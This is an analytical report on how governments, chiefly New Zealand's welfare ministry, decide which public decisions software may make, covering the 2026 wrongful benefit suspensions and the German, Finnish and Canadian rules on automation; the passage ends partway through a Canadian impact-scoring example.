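# Agency policies on automated and human decision-making in government

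## What these policies are and why agencies were asked to write them

A policy on automated and human decision-making sets out which of a government agency's decisions software may make, which an official must make, and who is responsible for the results. Agencies that pay benefits, grant visas, collect taxes or impose penalties make enormous numbers of these decisions, and now use software for part of the work. New Zealand is a useful case to study because its government surveyed its agencies in 2018, suggested that they write such a policy, and gave a reason that can be checked.

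An *assisted decision* is one that an official makes using a score, recommendation or summary produced by software. For example, someone who has previously received Jobseeker Support, New Zealand's unemployment benefit, might apply for it again. In the oldest arrangement, a case manager checks the claimant's income and circumstances and decides. In an assisted decision, the case manager still decides, but also sees a software-generated score rating how likely the claim is to be sound.

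In the remaining arrangement, a program compares the claim with the agency's records and restarts the payments if everything matches, without anyone opening the file. This is an *automated decision*, one in which no person is substantially involved at the time, although people wrote the rules beforehand. In practice, the Ministry of Social Development automates these re-grants when the claimant meets all the criteria and there are no issues, according to its *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard*.

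*Discretion* is the legal room a decision-maker has to use judgement when the rules do not fix the outcome. Checking a claimant's age involves no discretion, but assessing hardship does. Stats NZ's *Algorithm Assessment Report* (2018) gives hardship applications as a case where the ministry's staff can look past the standard rules to a person's other circumstances. An *adverse decision* is one that refuses, reduces, suspends or penalises. The distinction matters because the agency loses some money if software wrongly restarts a benefit, whereas a wrongful refusal means that a person with no income has to notice the error and then challenge it.

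### Four layers of rules

An agency's policy sits between rules that come from above and instructions that go out to staff below.

The highest-level rules are in statute. *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI* (Bocacao, Knott and Lensen, 2026) explains when New Zealand agencies need explicit legislation to automate. If an Act gives a power to a specified person, typically the chief executive, Parliament must legislate for a system's actions to count as that person's. These provisions usually require that the system work "with reasonable reliability", that a person always be available to do the job instead, and that the agency consult the Privacy Commissioner. The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the state accident insurer, mostly doesn't need such provisions because its Act gives most powers to "the Corporation" rather than to an individual.

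Parliament can also impose duties that apply whether people or automated systems make an agency's decisions. Under the Official Information Act 1982, people can ask for the internal rules behind decisions and for the reasons behind a decision that affects them personally. Parliament can require an agency to keep a policy as well. The New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) records that the welfare ministry's standard gets its authority from section 363A of that Act.

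Statutes rarely specify which decisions to automate. In May 2026 Parliament passed a welfare bill that lets the ministry approve an automated system "to make any decision" under specified provisions, with appropriate safeguards, according to B2B News's *AI-powered welfare reforms pushed to modernise MSD decision-making* (2026). The ministry still chooses which of those decisions to automate.

Government-wide directives rank below statute and are written by a central office for every agency. Canada's is the best known. Bocacao and colleagues note that it sets which levels of impact require peer review and who is qualified to do it, and that it allows lower-impact systems to run without direct human involvement. Other governments issue only guidance. The UK Government's *Ethics, Transparency and Accountability Framework for Automated Decision-Making* (2021) has seven points for departments,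 aimed at everyone from operational staff to ministers. New Zealand's current equivalent, the Government Chief Digital Officer's *Public Service AI Framework*, has five principles that agencies are "encouraged" to follow. A central office can set common safeguards and scale them to risk, but it cannot go through the individual decisions of dozens of agencies to identify which ones depend on judgement.

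An agency is well placed to write these policies because it knows its own decisions. Its staff know, for example, that one benefit depends on a few facts in a database and another on whether an applicant's story is believable. The agency can also enforce what it writes. Bocacao and colleagues argue that laws, standards and guidance take operational effect only once an agency builds them into its own policies and the chief executive backs them with managerial consequences.

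Operating instructions are the bottom layer, and they cover how officers handle individual cases. Immigration New Zealand's guidelines, for instance, set out how much checking officers should do on a visa application with a given risk rating. Such instructions can't be used to decide whether a case should go to an officer at all, which must already have been settled.

*Principles for the Safe and Effective Use of Data and Analytics* doesn't fill the gap either. The Privacy Commissioner and the Government Chief Data Steward (who heads Stats NZ, the national statistics office) issued its six principles in May 2018. On human oversight, its two main demands are that analytical processes "should never entirely replace human oversight" and that significant decisions should involve human judgement.

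Two managers could apply this principle to the Jobseeker claim in good faith and build opposite systems. One might reason that a person's whole income is obviously significant, so an official must look at every claim. The other might reason that there is nothing to judge when a claimant meets every criterion, and that a regular review of the system provides the oversight. The principles don't give staff the threshold they need.

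### The 2018 survey

The push for agency policies came in 2018, the same year as a controversy over profiling at Immigration New Zealand. In April, the public broadcaster RNZ revealed that the agency had spent 18 months piloting a model that used data such as age and gender to identify overstayers likely to cause trouble. The minister suspended the pilot, according to RNZ's *Immigration Minister puts controversial profiling programme on hold* (2018), and insisted that neither race nor nationality was a criterion. By July the agency had scrapped the work, and RNZ (2018) had obtained documents showing that one pilot scheme targeted Indian students.

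Officials proposed a stocktake of government algorithms in a briefing to ministers, *Review of Government Algorithms* (2018), available on data.govt.nz. They acknowledged that there was no central record of the tools agencies were using or the decisions those tools supported, and described the aim as keeping "public trust and confidence". Nine days later, the two ministers responsible announced the project in *Government to undertake urgent algorithm stocktake* (Curran and Shaw, 2018).

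Fourteen agencies answered a standard set of questions in June and July, and Stats NZ published the results in October. Three findings bear on automation policy:

- People made almost all significant decisions, including those that went against an applicant.
- Where agencies did automate, they mostly confined it to outcomes in the person's favour.
- Safeguards often depended on particular individuals, because the organisation had no policy to carry them.

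These descriptions may not be fully reliable, since the agencies described themselves. The chief executives of Stats NZ and the Department of Internal Affairs led the review, and both agencies were among the fourteen. The list of Immigration New Zealand's algorithms at the back of the report omits the overstayer model, which a newsroom had uncovered.

A bigger problem is that Stats NZ concentrated on "operational algorithms", which it defined as analytical processes that lead to or materially inform decisions with a significant effect on people. It asked only for illustrations of "business rules", simple rules that settle a case with little discretion, but these are the easiest to automate fully. In the agencies' answers, *Algorithm Assessment* (2018), on data.govt.nz, Inland Revenue estimated that its core system was calculating hundreds of automated decisions at any one time, and classed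 most decisions of that kind as business rules. "Almost all" is therefore an impression and isn't based on a count of decisions.

The finding about favourable outcomes has better support, because several agencies described systems designed to work this way. ACC was developing a model that could accept a claim or refer it to staff, but could not decline one. Internal Affairs automatically approved about 40% of passport renewals and sent any application that failed a check to an official. Immigration New Zealand's software rated visa applications for risk, but immigration officers still decided all of them, more than 800,000 a year.

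Stats NZ named two exceptions, both based on legislation. Inland Revenue could automatically take money from someone's bank account or wages to cover obligations such as child support, after giving them a chance to settle the matter themselves. A bill then before Parliament would let court systems order deductions for unpaid fines without an officer making the decision. Immigration New Zealand's submission appears to describe a third exception. When a passenger checks in overseas, an automated system checks their passport and visa and sends the airline a message, which can be "OK to Board" or a denial with an instruction to contact the agency. Being denied boarding would ordinarily count as an adverse outcome, but Stats NZ did not list it.

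The evidence that policies were missing is the most convincing, because agencies had every reason to mention any they had. The questionnaire suggested that they cite any written policy on automated decision-making. Inland Revenue replied that there was "no global documentation" across the organisation. Immigration New Zealand pointed to its Act and its operational manual. The Department of Corrections, which scores every offender's risk of returning to prison, relied on practice frameworks for each profession, which let a case manager, probation officer or psychologist override a score they think is wrong. That is a real safeguard, but it depends on the judgement of the person using it. Stats NZ found that only a minority of the fourteen agencies described a formal process for considering an algorithm's limitations, and that few regularly reviewed the algorithms they were already using.

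### The recommendation and its reason

Stats NZ's first recommendation was therefore that "consideration should be given to ways in which agencies could develop formal policies" on the balance between automated and human decision-making. It did not specify what such a policy should contain. Stats NZ's reason was that demonstrating accountability "at an organisational level" for decisions that directly affect people is key to maintaining public confidence in government. It cited no survey or study to support this.

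The reasoning is stranger given that Stats NZ had accepted a few paragraphs earlier that human decisions are not necessarily better than automated ones. Its case study on Corrections cited research in which even simple risk scales predicted reoffending better than trained experts did. Stats NZ argued for keeping people involved because "humans in the loop" are, for now, a form of transparency and personal accountability "more familiar to the public".

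Familiarity is a decent reason for personal accountability, where a claimant can ring a named case manager and argue with them. The recommendation, however, is about organisational accountability, which works only if people who are used to trusting or blaming an official are willing to place the same confidence in an institution with a good policy. Perhaps they are, but the report gives no reason to think so.

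The government did not take up the recommendation directly either. Its official response, the Government Chief Data Steward's *Improving Government Algorithm Transparency and Accountability* (2019), listed three actions: a draft charter, an independent ethics advisory group and better training. None of them required an agency to write a policy on the balance between automated and human decision-making.

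Agencies that sign the *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (July 2020, data.govt.nz) agree to rate their algorithms by the likelihood and impact of unintended harm. The rating determines whether they could, should or must apply the Charter's commitments. The commitment on human oversight has three parts: a contact point for public inquiries, a channel for challenging decisions, and a clear explanation of the role people play. An agency could meet all three while automating every refusal it issues, provided it explained clearly that people played no role.

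The Charter is also voluntary. The law firm Buddle Findlay says in *NZ Government Use Of Algorithms* that signatories decide which algorithms it covers and no new authority monitors whether they comply. By June 2023 the data.govt.nz page for the *Algorithm charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* listed 29 signatories, including every agency from the 2018 survey except Customs.

Most of the agencies that signed did not go on to set out in writing how they would balance automated and human decision-making. Bocacao and colleagues found in 2026 that most agencies with AI policies had written mainly about generative AI tools, covering which ones staff may use, what information they must keep out of them, and what training they need. A few of these policies include partial rules on automation. The police, for example, ban fully automated use of generative AI. The welfare ministry is the exception, with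 a mature standard for automation.

Stats NZ's claim that organisational accountability keeps public confidence is really several claims in a row, and each one can be tested:

1. The agency writes a policy that actually sorts its decisions, so that staff can tell which ones software may make.
2. Practice matches the policy. Where it calls for a person, that person can change the outcome and does consider it.
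3. When a decision is wrong, someone in the agency answers for it, and the agency finds the error and puts it right.
4. People outside the agency can see that all this is happening.
5. Seeing it, they go on believing that the agency decides fairly and competently.

The last step is the weakest as it stands, because public confidence may not match how an agency performs. An agency could complete the first three steps without the public noticing. Public confidence could also stay high for years in an agency that did none of this, until a reporter obtained the documents.

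## A complete policy: New Zealand's welfare ministry, 2022 to 2026

The Ministry of Social Development's Automated Decision-Making Standard specifies most of what the 2018 recommendation left out, from checks for bias to the handling of complaints, so it is a good test of whether staff can learn from a written policy which decisions software may make. It also tests whether practice follows the policy, because in 2026 the ministry wrongly suspended payments to thousands of people while the Standard was in force.

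### From internal rule to legal requirement

The ministry's leadership team approved the first version of the policy in 2022, when no law required it to have one. The Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement*, which officials wrote in February 2025 to support wider legal powers, lists the Privacy Commissioner's office, the Human Rights Commission, university researchers and a beneficiaries' advocacy group among those they consulted.

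Parliament gave the Standard legal backing on 1 July 2023, through section 363A of the Social Security Act. The section let the ministry approve automated systems, at first only for handling some child support payments. It also required the ministry to keep an approved standard in force, follow it, review it at least every three years and consult the Privacy Commissioner about changes. Section 363D gives clients the same rights of review and appeal as they would have against an official's decision. Section 363C lets staff replace an automated decision with a more favourable one, but only if the same legal provision would have allowed it.

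Even the first approved use could leave people worse off. According to the New Zealand Gazette notice of 30 June 2023, software would match child support payments to clients and count those payments as income, which can reduce a benefit. The ministry could do this without giving ten working days' notice.

The Ministry of Social Development's impact statement acknowledges that some of the ministry's automated processes contained discretionary decisions, and that it had clear legal authority only for the child support work. For example, the law let the ministry choose whether to review someone's benefit, but software started the annual reviews of certain benefits, asked clients for information, and suspended and then cancelled payments if they didn't complete the review.

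Parliament dealt with this in two steps. The Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Act 2025 turned the choice into a duty for several types of payment, which the ministry now had to check at least once every 52 weeks. A second bill passed its third reading under urgency on 29 May 2026, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). As introduced, this bill, the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, removed the list of four matters to which section 363A had confined automation and extended the power to welfare programmes that have no basis in legislation. The general power took effect on 1 July, new rules on children turning 18 on 4 September, and new rules on medical evidence on 30 November.

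These laws authorised software and also took away some of the ministry's discretion. Under the new medical rules, for example, the ministry "must suspend" a health-related benefit if the person misses the deadline for updated medical evidence. Previously, it could choose whether to stop the benefit. Staff can still extend the deadline by up to 40 working days for a good reason, but the person normally has to get in touch before the deadline passes.

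An agency can make a decision suitable for software by asking Parliament to replace "may" with "must" in the law, which leaves officials no judgement to exercise. But if the drafters forget an exception, officials have no power to make one later.

The current Standard dates from 7 May 2026, three weeks before the bill passed. The bill requires a standard to cover seven topics, which match headings the ministry had already written. It also adds the Human Rights Commission to the bodies the ministry must consult. The Ministry of Social Development does not appear to have reissued the Standard since. Its web page carries the May text, and the New Zealand Gazette notice of 1 July approves a new use of automation without changing the Standard.

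The May version is stronger than the one from 2023 in several places:

| Subject | 2023 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those affecting entitlement, eligibility or obligations | Adds sanctions and other requirements |
| Notice to the person | The use of automation, the outcome and how to challenge it | Adds who is accountable and any time limits |
| Review after a challenge | Cannot itself be an automated process | Reviewers can correct the decision and look beyond its automated part |
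| Monitoring | Regular | Regular and proportionate to risk, with resources agreed before launch |
| Problems found by monitoring | No instruction | Correct them as soon as practicable, or bring a person into the process |

### One suspension, clause by clause

The July notice allows software to do three things in the annual review of a carer who receives Orphan's Benefit. It can excuse her if she meets a listed exception, continue her payments if she confirms online that nothing has changed, or suspend them if she does not respond by the deadline.

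The Standard covers this decision because it affects her entitlement and no person was substantially involved. If an official had looked at her file before approving the suspension, the decision could have fallen outside the Standard, depending on whether the official's involvement was "substantial", a word the Standard does not define. The tests apply when someone proposes to automate a decision, so it is unclear how far they cover processes that were already running in 2022.

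The proposal would then have to pass an efficiency test. Automation must improve both efficiency and effectiveness, and the ministry must weigh the gain against the cost, the operational changes and the impact on the people affected. A suspension that needs no staff time would do well on this test. Automation must also not create burdens for clients, but the carer's form comes from the law on reviews, so the ministry could reasonably say that automation did not create that burden.

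Accuracy is much harder to ensure. Software can reliably establish that a date has passed and that the ministry has no completed review on record, but neither fact shows that the carer has lost her entitlement. She may be in hospital, she may never have received the letter, or the ministry may not have opened her form. The New Zealand Gazette text rightly addresses whether automation will "deny clients their correct entitlement". However, it requires assurance only "insofar as possible" and sets no maximum error rate, so the ministry decides how many wrongful suspensions are too many.

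The bias clause matters because everyone gets the same deadline, but some people find it harder to meet. In its impact statement, the Ministry of Social Development concedes that some disabled people may struggle to respond in time, and that stopping Orphan's Benefit automatically could affect children whose carers are unable to reply. The ministry offers extensions and exemptions, but these may do little for a carer who is too ill to phone and explain.

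If the ministry can't remove or sufficiently mitigate bias, it must involve a person in the decision. This is the only place where the Standard flatly requires a human decision-maker before a decision takes effect. But the Standard also lets the business owner, the official accountable for the process, accept the remaining risk of bias, so the requirement applies only if someone in the ministry concludes that the remaining bias is too serious to accept.

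An automated decision must be lawful, and it must also "align with policy intent". These are separate requirements because a system can follow an Act exactly and still produce a result that nobody wanted. They probably do not conflict in the carer's case, because the ministry intended to suspend people who do not respond.

The fraud assessment covers whether automation could make cheating more likely or more costly. Suspending the carer seems unlikely to do either, but letting people confirm "no change" online every year might. For some benefits, the New Zealand Parliament bill addresses this by requiring staff to consider asking for more information if certain details have not changed in three years, or if someone who receives only supplementary help declares no income.

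Officials check some decisions to keep paying people, but if someone does not respond, software can stop their payments without an official looking at the case. In 2018, agencies mostly did the opposite, automating approvals and sending doubtful cases to staff. The new checks protect the ministry from overpaying. The carer gets a warning letter and can ask for more time, but no official has to find out why she has not responded.

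After the suspension, the ministry must tell her the outcome, how automation produced it, who is accountable, and how and when she can challenge it. If it withholds part of the explanation, for example to prevent fraud, it must tell her what it left out and why.

The Standard guarantees her a human reviewer only if she challenges the decision. The reviewer can correct the suspension and consider wider circumstances, such as a stay in hospital. But she may go without the money until she completes the review or wins her challenge.

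The ministry must also monitor the process, and must agree beforehand how to do so and who will pay. If the ministry finds a fault, it can bring a person into the process or correct the fault as soon as practicable. If it chooses to correct the fault, the business owner accepts the risks in the meantime, and the clause does not require the ministry to pause suspensions. Internal teams oversee a compliance review at least every three years.

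The chief executive can approve an exception to any of these requirements. The Standard lists no grounds for doing so and does not require the ministry to publish the exception.

### What the Standard allows

The Standard is a procedure for approving automation. It doesn't reserve any category of decision for officials.

The clause on discretion is the clearest example. Before the ministry automates a discretionary decision, it must identify any legal risks, which must be "mitigated, removed, or accepted by the Business Owner". The option to accept a risk means that an official can recognise that the ministry might be acting unlawfully, sign for the risk and go ahead. This is a realistic possibility, because the ministry had already automated discretionary reviews without clear legal authority.

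The Standard would help somewhat with the two managers' disagreement about automating the Jobseeker claim, but it would not settle it. The manager who wanted to automate would have to assess accuracy and bias, name a business owner and set up a way to challenge refusals. A fully automated system could meet the Standard, but the ministry could also keep officials involved, because nothing requires it to automate.

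The ministry has promised the public a narrower use of automation than the Standard allows. *Modernising our processes*, a web page from the ministry's benefits service, Work and Income, tells clients that the new power is for rules-based decisions "where no discretion is required" and that the technology is not generative AI. The Standard contains neither limit, and its definitions explicitly cover discretionary decisions, as well as algorithms derived from patterns in machine learning. The ministry may well intend to keep its promise, but a web page does not bind the staff who approve new systems. The ministry could add both limits to the Standard.

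### The ministry's case and its critics

The Ministry of Social Development makes millions of decisions a year and regards many of them as straightforward. Its best argument for automating them is that doing so saves staff time. Before the 2023 child support changes, it estimated that automation would save it from hiring about 150 full-time staff to deal with roughly 50,800 affected families a year. The ministry also points to the more than 400,000 work capacity certificates it processed in a year for people receiving Jobseeker Support because of a health condition, injury or disability. Many of these repeat the previous certificate. Having an official retype them would delay payments without making the decisions better.

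The financial argument is less straightforward. In its *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2026) for the bill, the Ministry of Social Development expects the 2025 and 2026 laws to save $158 million over five years after operating costs. Only about $20.5 million of that would come from the 2026 bill, all from the change for children turning 18.

Only some of these savings are in staff time. The earlier impact statement attributes part of the package's savings to more eligibility checks, more people receiving the correct rate, and more suspensions and cancellations. Stopping payments to people who no longer qualify is a legitimate saving, but the ministry also saves money if someone who still qualifies never manages to respond.

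The Privacy Commissioner's office supported the stronger safeguards but objected to the power itself. According to the disclosure statement, the office "remains concerned about the use of a general authorising provision". The Legislation Design and Advisory Committee, which advises on how bills are drafted, also raised the risks of such a broad power in October 2025. The ministry says it strengthened oversight in response and that, on balance, the safeguards are enough.

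None of those safeguards amounts to outside control. In its impact statement, the ministry considered and rejected four stronger options: listing every automated process in legislation, putting the Standard's main principles into law, putting the whole Standard into law, and having outsiders check compliance. It argued that legislating would make the rules too slow to change, and that external reviewers would be expensive and hard to find. The bill's seven compulsory topics are a small step towards putting the main principles into law, but the ministry still decides what to say on each topic.

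Critics outside government focused on this freedom. CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* argues that "straightforward" has no fixed meaning, so the ministry itself decides which decisions are simple and which are complex. This is correct, and the Standard does not define that boundary either. The group also objects that the ministry can change the Standard whenever it likes without going to Parliament. That is slightly overstated, since the ministry must consult two independent bodies and publish the result, though neither body can veto a change.

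The Law Society had made a related objection in April 2025 to an earlier expansion of automation into benefit sanctions. RNZ (2025) reported that the Society wanted Parliament to drop the clause because some sanctions involve evaluative judgement, and that it doubted the 2022 Standard was an effective safeguard.

### The payments suspended in 2026

The first large trial of the new approach began in March 2026, when the 2025 Act took effect. The ministry started sending annual checks, called Confirming Your Circumstances, to people on several types of payment. It expected to check about 330,000 clients a year and to suspend the payments of those who did not respond in time.

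Two separate errors became known in August. In September the ministry published its own review of them, which one of its general managers wrote and an independent director peer reviewed.

The first concerned the Winter Energy Payment, which helps people heat their homes. If someone receiving New Zealand Superannuation (the state pension) or a Veteran's Pension missed the deadline for a check on another payment, they could lose their winter payment too, which the ministry had never intended. According to the Ministry of Social Development's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026), the error affected 16,270 people, and the most owed to any one person was $301.06.

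The cause was the drafting of the law. Officials meant the winter payment to continue, but the Act contained no clause to protect it. Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* reports that nobody had secured an explicit decision on this, and that the system applied the law as written. An official applying the same law by hand should have reached the same result.

On 30 April, two days after the season's payments began, a staff member asked about pensioners' heating money being cut off. More questions followed from staff, clients and MPs' offices, and for three months the ministry replied that the system was working as the legislation intended. Senior leaders did not learn the full extent of the problem until 13 August.

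Having a person review each case before suspension might therefore have changed very little, because the people who looked at these cases concluded that the suspensions were correct. The power to substitute a more favourable decision may not have helped either, since the same provision has to allow that decision. The ministry needed somebody to raise the question with the people who wrote the law.

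The fault was in the law, but automation made the mistake easier to repeat. Software can apply a faulty rule to thousands of people without anyone considering each case. Officials working by hand would probably have applied it more slowly, which might have given the ministry more time to act on the first complaint.

The second error was a backlog, in which automation played a larger part. The ministry had expected about a third of respondents to report a change in their circumstances, but around 80% did, and staff had to assess each change. Only about 46% of reviews arrived digitally, which added to the work, and a routine system patch disrupted the emails telling clients that they had new correspondence. Forms piled up, and the ministry suspended the benefits of people who had already sent theirs in.

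The Ministry of Social Development counted 2,460 clients on main benefits and 11,990 receiving supplementary assistance with suspensions caused by the backlog. Average arrears were $390 for those on main benefits and $140 for those receiving supplementary assistance. The two groups overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. Some clients also had their suspensions lifted before the next payment was due and lost nothing.

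Staff shortages and a bad forecast created this backlog, but it led to suspended benefits because the ministry had automated suspensions for non-response while leaving most of the returned forms to staff. Suspensions continued on schedule while forms sat unread. If officials had also been making every suspension, an overloaded office would probably have fallen behind on both tasks, and many people would have gone on being paid while they waited.

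This is a fault in how the ministry joined the two halves of the process. Nothing in the published findings suggests that software miscalculated anyone's entitlement. The suspension step seems to have depended on whether the ministry had processed a client's response, when it should have depended on whether the client had sent one. A rule postponing suspension once a form had arrived would have protected these people, even with the same backlog.

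The opposition parties and the union mostly blamed how the government had made the law and staffed the ministry. The Labour Party's *Luxon and Upston need to apologise to Kiwis* (2026) cited up to 700 job cuts and a bill that skipped the select committee stage, where the public can make submissions. The Public Service Association's national secretary, Fleur Fitzsimons, complained of complex changes landing on "a workforce that's already lost hundreds of colleagues to cuts". News Wire, a site that publishes AI-written articles, quoted her in *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026).

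The Green Party's Ricardo Menéndez March came closer to identifying the design problem. In News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026), he criticises a system that sends out automated notices without "enough humans to process that documentation". His account fits the backlog well, but it does not explain the winter payments, because more staff would not have closed the gap in the law. Both errors arose from the 2025 Act, not from the general power that Parliament passed in May 2026, and the first complaint came two months before that power took effect.

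Ministers did not know whether processing delays had cost beneficiaries their payments. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon told Parliament he was confident they had not. He later said that his statement had been correct at the time and that he had found out about the problem only that morning, according to 1News' *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out* (2026). Social development minister Louise Upston first answered "no" to a similar question, then changed her answer to "possibly".

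The ministry's reporting systems didn't show how many people's payments it had suspended because of its own delays, so staff had to go through 51,000 client files individually. The ministry has since restored the payments and paid the arrears, but the Act does not authorise compensation for a wrongful suspension.

The ministry's review recommended changing the law to protect the winter payment, checking that legislation and systems match the policy, watching more closely for problems after a launch, and having someone independent challenge workload forecasts. The second and third recommendations largely repeated the version of the Standard in force when the checks began, which required automated decisions to align with policy intent and to be monitored regularly to confirm that they were producing the expected results.

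## Deciding which decisions may be automated

The welfare ministry's Standard tells staff how to seek approval for an automated process, but it doesn't tell them which decisions must stay with an official. That takes a sorting rule, and governments have mostly built theirs from four tests:

1. Does the law allow software to make the decision?
2. Does the decision call for discretion?
3. How much harm could a mistake do?
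4. Does the outcome favour the person or count against them?

An agency has to apply these tests to each outcome separately, because a single benefit involves many decisions. Granting the benefit might pass all four tests while suspending it fails two. Finland's Legal Register Centre, which handles fines and court registers, for example, makes a separate written decision for each kind of matter it automates, according to its *Automated decision-making*.

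### What the law permits

In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an agency issue a ruling entirely by machine only if another legal provision permits it and the agency has no room for judgement. The section covers two kinds of judgement. *Ermessen* is the freedom to choose what to do once the facts satisfy the legal conditions, such as whether to revoke a licence after a breach. *Beurteilungsspielraum* is leeway in deciding whether the facts satisfy a condition, such as whether a candidate has passed an oral exam.

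Section 35a therefore authorises nothing by itself, so legislators have to decide, area by area, where agencies may automate. They did so for tax assessments in the Tax Code, which uses "exclusively automated" where section 35a uses "wholly". *Germany* (2026), a survey of the country's automation law, treats the two as synonyms.

Finland instead gave all its authorities a general permission to automate. Since 1 May 2023, its Administrative Procedure Act (available on the legal database Finlex) has let an authority decide a case automatically if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration. If something does, an official can assess that part, and the software can then complete the decision. The software must follow processing rules the authority drew up in advance, and it can't decide a request to correct an earlier decision.

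Under Finland's Information Management Act, an authority must write a *deployment decision* before it switches a system on. The decision must include the legal grounds for using the system, the documents behind it, the start date, the name of the decision-maker and a contact for questions (section 28 d, reproduced in Cyberday's *28 d §: Päätös käyttöönotosta*). If a change to the system puts those grounds in doubt, the authority must write a new decision. It must also publish the current decision on its website (section 28 e, reproduced in Cyberday's *28 e §: Tiedottaminen*).

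KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024), one of these documents, is a decision covering the statements on jobseekers that benefit payers rely on. It explains why the centre, which supports Finland's employment services, thinks software can issue these statements and when a case must go to an official. A case can leave the automated route if the jobseeker's information conflicts with other records, and always does if the jobseeker accepts the centre's offer to comment. For at least five years after closing a case, the centre must be able to show which rules determined the outcome and where an official took part.

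This is more demanding than New Zealand's Standard, which lets a business owner accept a legal risk and go ahead. A Finnish authority has to explain in public why a type of case needs no individual judgement. But the authority still assesses its own system, and nobody can appeal against its decision to deploy it. A jobseeker can only challenge what happened in her own case. She can't appeal against the employment authority's statement, but she can ask the authority to reconsider it or appeal against the benefit payer's decision.

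The Finnish model also leaves little room for machine learning. The government's notes on the law describe processing rules as rules that a person draws up beforehand, and the KEHA Centre confirms that it doesn't use learning systems or probabilistic reasoning to make automated decisions.

Both countries' rules apply only to full automation. At the Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH), software drafts some decisions for an officer to handle, and the office doesn't count these as automated. An agency could therefore avoid the restrictions by having an officer complete the process, even if that officer has no time to read the file.

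### "Good and sufficient reason"

Germany and Finland both try to keep software from deciding cases that need judgement, so they must be able to recognise those cases. This can be hard. In New Zealand, for example, someone who misses a compulsory appointment can avoid a benefit sanction if she had a "good and sufficient reason".

If she was in hospital, any official would accept that, and software could confirm it from an admission record. If her bus didn't come, most officials would probably accept that too, but some would ask whether she could have caught a later one. If she stayed at home because a violent former partner was waiting near the office, there may be no record of that, so an official has to listen to her and decide whether to believe her. The same phrase therefore works almost like a rule for the hospital stay but requires judgement for the former partner.

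Finland's government anticipated this problem. According to the KEHA Centre's summary, the government's notes on the 2023 law allow automation if the answer follows clearly from the law and the facts, or if the law is open to interpretation but the authority always decides cases of a certain type in the same way. Hospital stays would probably qualify. Officials still exercise judgement when they write the rule, but not in each case.

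In Germany, a vague phrase in a statute doesn't automatically give an agency *Beurteilungsspielraum*, because the courts usually decide for themselves what such phrases mean and treat only one answer as correct. Section 35a might therefore allow software to apply such a phrase if another law authorised it, even though most people would say that applying it takes judgement.

Courts in New Zealand, Canada and Britain do not let an official who has discretion follow a policy so rigidly that she ignores an unusual case, an error lawyers call *fettering* discretion. An agency that turns its usual practice into code therefore needs a way to send unusual cases to a person.

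It is also safer to automate decisions to excuse people than decisions to sanction them. A list of accepted reasons can show that someone had a good reason for missing an appointment, but it can't show that she had none, because her reason may not be on the list. Software could safely excuse the hospital patient, but it should refer everyone else to an official, who would decide whether to impose a sanction.

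An agency can describe the same system as both discretionary and non-discretionary. In 2025 Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) announced software that approves the eligibility of routine applications to extend a study permit. Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) reports that these applications meet all the "non-discretionary" requirements. Yet according to the same article, IRCC recorded in its own assessment that the system makes assessments requiring "judgment or discretion". Both descriptions might be defensible, since someone had to use judgement to choose the rules. But a policy that simply banned automating discretionary decisions would allow or forbid this system depending on which description was used.

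An agency can reduce this uncertainty by listing the phrases in its legislation that call for judgement, such as "reasonable", "hardship" and "good and sufficient reason". Officials would make the decisions that depend on these phrases, except in types of case that the agency has listed and published. Staff could then look up whether a decision may be automated, which would help them more than a definition of discretion.

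### Scoring the harm

Canada puts most weight on the third test. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to rate each system by the harm it could do, and the rating determines the safeguards. The government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

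Unlike the German and Finnish laws, the Directive also covers decisions that officers make with the help of automated systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the Directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid it by adding an officer to the process.

The rating comes from an *impact assessment*, a structured questionnaire that a department completes at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The current scoring, set out in Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, works like this:

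1. The department answers 65 questions about risk. The points add up to a *raw impact score* of at most 169.
2. It answers 41 questions about how it will manage the risks. These give a *mitigation score* of at most 77.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, which in practice means 62 points, the department deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise the raw score stands.
4. It divides the result by 169 to get a percentage, which determines the impact level.

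The table shows what each level required of people before the 2025 amendment. According to the Secretariat's May 2026 guidance, expert review and human involvement still increase with the level.

| Level | Score | Expected impact | Who may decide | Expert review | Staff training | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief | Software alone | None | None | None |
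| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term | Software alone | At least one expert | Documentation about the system | None |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | An official makes the final decision and can intervene at set points | At least one expert | Documentation and courses | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | As for Level III | At least two experts | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

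The experts can come from inside government. A data science team at another federal department reviewed one of IRCC's work permit models, according to IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*.

A hypothetical example shows how the scoring works. A department pays a rent supplement to people on low incomes, and its new software compares each tenant's declared income with tax records. If the records show an income too high to qualify, the software stops the payments without an official looking at the case. The points below are assumed, but the reasons for them are the kind the questionnaire asks about, as listed in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

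| Risk area | Why the system gets points | Score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Intense public scrutiny, disadvantaged clients, barriers for some disabled people | 14 | 22 |
| System | An outside company built it, and there is no manual alternative if it fails | 8 | 17 |
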